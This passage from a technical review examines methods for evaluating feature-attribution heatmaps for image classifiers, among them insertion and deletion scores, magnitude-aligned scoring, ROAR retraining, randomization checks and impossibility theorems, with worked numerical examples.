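Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels. A heatmap that gives the top pixel 60% of the credit gets the same score as one that gives it 28%, as long as the order is the same. Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), the main measure in *FRInGe*, is meant to repair this. After each step of an insertion test, it compares the share of the model's confidence that has returned, $r$, with the share of the total attribution that belongs to the restored pixels, $d$. The score for the step is

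$$z = r - |r - d|$$

with negative values set to zero, and the final score is the area under the curve of $z$. The deletion version adds the mismatch instead of subtracting it.

Suppose an image has four pixels, and restoring them one at a time brings the confidence back to 60%, 90%, 100% and 100% of its original level. The ordinary insertion score is 0.75. A heatmap with attributions of 60, 30, 10 and 0 matches the confidence at every step, so its score stays at 0.75. A heatmap with attributions of 28, 26, 24 and 22 has only 28% of its total attribution in the first pixel, which is 0.32 below the restored confidence, so $z$ at that step is $0.60 - 0.32 = 0.28$. Subtracting the gap at each step lowers the final score to 0.525.

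By this measure, AGI again scores lower than IG on all six networks in *FRInGe*, averaging 0.492 against IG's 0.546 on the insertion version. FRInGe scores highest on five of them. Martino and Tschiatschek did not tune their method on MAS, so this result is somewhat less circular than the method's insertion scores.

But MAS uses the same kind of half-blurred photographs, so it has the same problems, and it also assumes a particular way of sharing credit. Suppose the model can recognize the class from either of two pixels, so restoring one brings back all its confidence. Giving each pixel half the credit seems fair, but it scores 0.5, while giving all the credit to one pixel scores 0.75. MAS therefore penalizes explanations that divide credit evenly between interchangeable features, which are common in photographs.

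*FRInGe* also reports infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict the change in the class score when faint random noise is added to the photograph. AGI does better than IG on all six networks. But the test may be poor at distinguishing good heatmaps from empty ones. On ResNet-18, five of the eleven methods scored 0.057 or 0.058. A heatmap of zeros would predict no change, so its score would be the average squared change in the output. Methods with very small attributions should score close to that value, which is presumably why these five scores are so similar.

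### Planting the answer, or training again

If nobody knows which features a model should need, experimenters can build data in which the informative features are known. Earlier examples include the uninformative block in BlockMNIST and the tumors that Geiger and colleagues implanted in healthy brain scans. Such tests can catch a method that highlights something the model ignores. However, the features that are informative in the data may differ from those the model uses.

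The difference between what predicts the class and what the model uses is clearest for features that help only by canceling noise. Suppose one measurement is $a = s + n$, where $s$ depends on the class and $n$ is noise from the scanner, and a second measurement $b = n$ records only that noise. A good model computes $a - b$ and recovers $s$ exactly. On its own, $b$ has no relationship to the class, so a test with planted truth might count any attribution to it as an error. But the model uses $b$, so a faithful explanation has to include it.

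Planting a backdoor in the network narrows this gap. The experimenter trains the network to predict a chosen class whenever a small patch appears, then removes the patch to confirm that the prediction depends on it. But a compact patch with a strong effect is the easiest feature for an explanation method to find. A method that finds it can still miss faint texture spread over a whole animal, which is the kind of feature that adversarial examples exploit.

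Retraining addresses the problem that altered images differ from those the network was trained on. In the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures the drop in accuracy on the altered test images. The test images now resemble the training images, so a large drop suggests that the removed pixels were informative.

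Retraining tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose either of two features is enough to separate the classes, but the original model uses only the first. A correct explanation would highlight only that feature. After the experimenter removes it, a new model learns the second feature and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. The removal can also reveal the class, because a bird-shaped hole in every picture of a bird is easy to learn. We therefore learn more from retraining about how information is spread through a dataset than about one network's decision on one photograph.

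### Randomizing the weights

A randomization check, like the one AGI passed, requires only that the heatmap change when random numbers replace the learned weights. The usual version starts at the output, randomizes one more layer at a time, and compares the heatmap with the original after each step.

Some methods fail, including one in *Playing the Network Backward* whose heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after every layer of ViT-B/16 was randomized. The paper also examines the calculation behind the heatmap, which it represents as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the pixels. It measures the distance between two sets on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no path in common). This distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomized and soon reached the level expected of an entirely random network, even for methods whose heatmaps kept their structure.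 So the calculation had changed, but reducing millions of paths to one number per pixel hid the change. This doesn't help a user who sees only the heatmap, and the paper accepts that the methods still fail.

Passing a randomization check is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Reversing a perfectly faithful heatmap, so that the most important pixel ranks last, makes it wrong, but the reversed map depends on the learned weights just as strongly as the original and would pass every randomization check. Methods based on attacks should also pass easily, since an attack on a random network will usually push the pixels in different directions from an attack on the trained one.

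### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for some questions, no amount of testing could identify a correct method among those that are both complete and linear. This large family includes IG and SHAP. With several baselines, completeness refers to their average output. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

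The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. It also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and that the baseline is chosen before the model and lies at least partly outside the range of inputs the user is asking about. Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the user's question from the attributions is, in the worst case, no better than guessing.

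Three models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 show why:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | $-1$ |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in every row, even though a small increase in $x$ would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. Linearity extends the argument to many features because the proof can then treat each feature's function separately.

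IG satisfies both properties, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the attributions of methods that satisfy both. In the table, 1 is the correct value for how much the output differs between the baseline and the input. The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not show how often the inference fails for trained networks. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and here it answers the local question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model at the relevant inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution method.

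The theorem as stated doesn't cover methods with an adversarial baseline, because their baseline depends on the model, but a small example shows that they can fail in the same way. Suppose the input is 2 and the margin is $x - 1$, so the boundary is at 1. Suppose a second margin is also zero at 1, rises to 1.5 at $x = 1.5$, falls with slope $-1$ until $x = 2.2$, and then stays level. Both margins equal 1 at the input, and both have their nearest boundary point at 1. BIG applied to the margin gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases, but a small increase in $x$ from the input raises the first margin and lowers the second. The user does learn from the search that no boundary point is less than 1 away from the input, but this information comes from the boundary point's location and is not in the heatmap.

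*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a second theorem. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. With such data, one model can rely more on feature $a$ and an equally accurate model more on feature $b$. A faithful ranking must put $a$ first for one and $b$ first for the other, so it cannot stay the same for both. Neighboring pixels are often nearly identical, so the result is relevant to photographs. But it concerns stability from one trained model to another, and does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single network. It is mainly a reason not to mark a method down because its heatmaps change when someone retrains the model.

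### When imperfect tests agree

None of these tests is reliable alone, but several unreliable tests can still be informative together. Suppose each of three tests picks the more faithful of two methods 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three pick the same method, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

Some results agree across the recent comparisons. AttEXplore has a higher insertion score than IG on all five networks in both *ABE* and the tests by Yavari and colleagues. *ABE*'s authors helped to develop AttEXplore, but Yavari and colleagues wrote their own version from the published equations. SmoothGrad, which needs no boundary search, beats IG on both insertion and deletion on all five networks in *ABE* and all six in *FRInGe*. These orderings stayed the same despite changes of research team, program and scoring that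 reversed the order of AGI and IG.

However, this calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If all three tests are always wrong in the same cases, they give no more evidence than one test, and the probability stays at 70%. Insertion, deletion and MAS all alter photographs in similar ways, so agreement among them adds less evidence than it seems to. Localization ignores the model entirely, so it has different weaknesses, and agreement with it should count for more. On MaxViT-T, FAMPE beats AttEXplore on insertion, deletion and both localization measures. On VGG-16, FAMPE does better on the two removal tests but AttEXplore does better on the share of attribution inside the boxes, so the case for FAMPE is weaker there.
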